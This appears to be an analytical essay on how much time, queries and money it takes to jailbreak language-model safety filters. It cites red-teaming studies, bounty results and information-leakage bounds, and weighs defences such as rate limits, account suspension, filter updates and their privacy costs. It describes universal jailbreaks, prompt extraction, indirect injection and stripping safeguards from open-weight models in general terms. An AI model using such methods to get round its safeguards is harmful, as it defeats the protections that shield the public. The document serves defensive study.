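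With language models, the need for a good answer limits the attacker, rather than ε. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how two jailbreaks affected Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one and 49 per cent with the other. A prompt can therefore get past a filter and still produce a poor answer. The difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find prompts that reduce accuracy less, as Cunningham and colleagues warn.

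### Prompts that work more than once

An attacker who gets one picture past an upload filter usually has to search again to get the next one through, whereas a successful prompt may work for many questions. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe for consistently getting harmful, accurate information out of a model. It resembles the universal perturbations that mislead an image classifier on most pictures, but it is easier to share because anyone can copy and paste text.

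Once one person finds a universal jailbreak and shares it, others can use it without searching for their own. If the search takes 30 hours and 1,000 people use the jailbreak, that averages less than two minutes of searching per user.

OWASP estimates that prompt injections and attempts to extract sensitive data may take dozens to hundreds of crafted inputs. At one query a minute, 300 inputs take five hours. OWASP adds that such attacks don't always need trial and error, because attackers can often use standard inputs known to work, and that rate limits have no effect on attacks that need only one try.

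A company can at least find out how well its model resists jailbreaks already in circulation. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, has published a test that measures a system's safety first with ordinary prompts and then with widely known jailbreaks. The drop between the two results is the system's "resilience gap". A small gap means an attacker would probably have to search for a new jailbreak, but it doesn't show how long that search would take.

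An attacker who has found a misleading image only has to upload it once, but one who has found a way past a language model's safety filter may have to ask dozens of questions to get help with a complicated process. Those questions give the defender more chances to notice the attacker after the search is over.

### How much an answer reveals

A language model's answer can contain much more information than a filter's yes or no. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, relate this information to the number of queries an attack takes. They let T stand for what the attacker wants to find out, such as whether an attack will succeed or what a developer's hidden instructions to the model contain. I is the mutual information between an answer and T, which is the average number of bits about T that one query reveals. With κ for the probability of failure that the attacker accepts, their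 bound is:

q ≥ log₂(1/κ) / I

I is the most that any one query can reveal on average. If κ is 0.01, the numerator is about 6.6, so an attacker who learns at most 0.01 bits per query would need at least 664 queries, and one who learns at most 0.1 bits would need at least 67. The bound assumes that T stays fixed during the attack and that each answer depends only on the query, T and fresh randomness.

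The formula can overstate the minimum number of queries when T has only two possible values. Suppose T is equally likely to be yes or no, and a single answer reveals it completely. I is then one bit and the attacker needs one query, but the formula gives seven. The proof relies on Fano's inequality, a standard result that links errors to missing information, which for a yes-or-no unknown and κ = 0.01 supports a minimum of only about 0.92/I. The formula is more reliable when T is one of a very large number of possibilities, such as the exact text of hidden instructions, and the answers are independent once T is fixed.

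An attacker can also get a prompt through without first learning anything from the model. For example, someone who copies a working jailbreak from a website succeeds on the first query.

The experiments better support the claim about how the number of queries scales. Kaneko and Baldwin attacked seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Llama 4, with at most 2,000 queries per attack. They tried to jailbreak the models and, on some, to extract hidden instructions and recover text that the researchers had made the model forget. When each query depended on earlier answers, doubling the estimated information per query roughly halved the number of queries needed. The table gives their approximate results for different kinds of output. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model writes, and logits are its raw scores for possible tokens.

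| What the attacker sees | Queries | Time at one query a minute |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | About 1,000 | 17 hours |
| The answer and its logits | About 100 | 1.7 hours |
| The answer and the model's written reasoning | A few dozen | Up to about an hour |

Hiding the logits and the reasoning therefore makes these attacks at least ten times as long. As with image classifiers, hiding them protects much less against attackers who don't use them. Attackers who reworded their prompts without using earlier answers needed far more queries, and that number did not fall in proportion to the information revealed.

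The query counts depend on a generous definition of success. Kaneko and Baldwin considered a jailbreak successful if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the answer as harmful. Such an answer may be vague or wrong, so getting useful information could take more queries. Most of the models tested were also small or are now old, so the counts may not apply to a recent model with a dedicated safety filter.

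### Thousands of hours of red teaming

Most of the published evidence on language models' safety filters comes from red teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a large test at Anthropic, which develops Claude. One filter checks prompts and another checks answers. Both learn from examples that a language model writes according to a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content.

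Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail an unprotected model would give, although some participants extracted harmful information. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed at first, but the cause was a fault in the surrounding software, not in the filters.

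The prototype also refused many more harmless requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues then built filters that were practical to deploy. These raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent. In automated tests, the protected model refused more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent without the filters. However, the human testers spent their thousands of hours on the stricter prototype.

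Cunningham and colleagues later tested four systems with eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and as a universal jailbreak if it got answers to all eight. The previous system filtered prompts and answers separately. Its replacement, an exchange classifier, reads each answer together with its prompt. The two-stage system saves money by sending only suspicious exchanges to the more expensive filter. The production system also uses a probe, a classifier that reads the language model's internal activity and is very cheap to run.

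| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous filters | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 |

The four universal jailbreaks against the previous filters took an average of 27 hours each, by the participants' own estimates, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks against the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

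Red teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in the production system in about 1,736 hours of testing, and it took 30 hours to find. This is the best result of the four, but one vulnerability is too few for a precise comparison. At the rate for the previous filters, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12 per cent chance of one or none. The tests also differed in the language model behind the filters, and in some cases in the questions and rewards. The differences in computation are much clearer. The exchange classifier used 50 per cent more computation than the previous filters, while the two-stage system used only 28 per cent as much as the previous filters and the production system 3.5 per cent. The production system refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary queries.

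The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes universal jailbreaks in every system the institute tested, though some took much more work than others. An expert needed ten minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one leading system, and more than seven hours to get them from another released six months later. The expert found and used a publicly known weakness in the first system and developed a new attack for the second. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

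These figures cover one of the most heavily defended subjects. The institute found that safeguards were often much weaker for other kinds of requests, and that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack, so a company can't expect safeguards to improve automatically as its models do.

### Why hours and queries are not interchangeable

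The red teamers who attacked Anthropic's production system made about 114 queries an hour. At that pace, the 30 hours behind the successful attack would amount to about 3,400 of the 198,000 total queries. The rest were mostly other people's unsuccessful work. The 3,400 figure is more relevant to how long one determined attacker might take, which would be less than two and a half days under a cap of one query a minute. If many people are searching and will share whatever they find, the total is more relevant. A single account would need 137 days to make 198,000 queries under the same cap, but a large group could divide them among many accounts.

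Hours spent on an attack also include work that doesn't query the target, such as reading, planning and trying prompts on another model. A rate limit doesn't slow this work. A cap of one query a minute allows 420 queries in seven hours, so an expert who thinks for several minutes between attempts may never notice it. But a program that sends 5,000 prompts at one a second would take three and a half days under the cap instead of about an hour and a half.

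Both kinds of search occur in practice. According to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express, the UK institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. In another test, the team sent thousands of automated prompts to a different, unnamed system before getting a forbidden answer. The six hours of skilled work and the thousands of prompts can't be converted into a common measure.

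A third measure is how much money an attack costs. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, which is a different standard from Anthropic's. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost roughly $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacks found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those models above $14,200. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a cost of $24 for Grok's weakest subject.

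FAR.AI combined publicly documented techniques and left out more complex and expensive attacks. Its dollar figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing the models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The tests measured whether the safeguards failed, not how useful the answers would have been.

The difference between models matters because an attacker can often choose among them. Someone who wants to post a picture on a particular site has to get past that site's filter, but someone who wants information can ask any sufficiently capable model. If one company raises the cost of a search to $14,200 and another leaves it at $58, the attacker will probably go to the second. The attacker could also use a model whose parameters are public and remove its safeguards or switch them off.

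### Monitoring accounts and updating filters

A company can make the search harder by acting on failed attempts. Each prompt that a safety filter blocks is flagged, and several flagged prompts from one account are strong evidence of a search. Suppose a service suspends an account after three flagged prompts. If the filter blocks 0.05 per cent of harmless prompts, independently of each other, an honest user who sends 200 prompts has about a 1 in 6,500 chance of losing the account. An attacker whose prompts are blocked half the time would lose an account after about six prompts, and would struggle to keep up 114 queries an hour without a large supply of accounts.

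Monitoring can also combine evidence from several prompts when no single prompt is suspicious enough to block. OWASP recommends recording who used the model and when, along with inputs, outputs and warnings from other controls. The stateful detectors described earlier look for nearly identical images, but prompts with the same aim can have few words in common, so a detector for text has to compare meanings. It may then mistake a student who keeps rephrasing a difficult question for an attacker.

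Identity checks make replacement accounts more expensive and let the company exclude a person instead of an account. They help less against indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions in an email or web page that somebody else's assistant reads. The attacker may have no account on the victim's system, and the assistant is acting for a legitimate user. OWASP notes that authentication confirms a user's identity but not their intent. For assistants that can take actions, it recommends capping the number of actions per session, with tighter caps for assistants that read untrusted material. These caps can limit the damage from an injection but don't prevent it.

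Fast updates reduce the value of a successful search. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it. If an attacker finds a prompt after 30 hours and the company blocks it a day later, he has searched for longer than he could use the prompt. Sharing the prompt lets more people use it, but also makes the company more likely to see it. Developers can update constitutional classifiers by adding a new kind of forbidden content to the written rules, generating new examples and retraining the filters.

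The company has to hear about the jailbreak before it can fix it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. A private attacker has no reason to report it. An update can also leave similar prompts working, and updates don't reach copies of a public model that people have already downloaded.

### The cost to privacy and access

Monitoring prompts is more intrusive than counting them. The UK AI Security Institute reports that over a third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support or social interaction, so stored conversations may be very personal. Keeping them longer helps a company connect attempts made weeks apart, but exposes more people if somebody steals or misuses the records. OWASP notes that privacy law may restrict what a service can log and how long it can keep it. A company can reduce this risk by keeping full text only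 for flagged conversations, but it would then lose the harmless-looking prompts that might have revealed a careful search.

Some users also get more false alarms than others. The average of 0.05 per cent includes people who ask only for recipes or help with a letter. A biologist or chemist is more likely to send prompts that look dangerous, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. If the filter blocked 2 per cent of a biologist's prompts, she could expect four flags in 200 prompts and would probably lose her account under the three-flag rule.

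The company could verify her profession and give her account a looser filter. That would restore her access, but she would have to hand over personal documents, and her account would become worth stealing. People who can't prove their identity, or who have good reasons to stay anonymous, would have to accept the stricter filter or go without the service.
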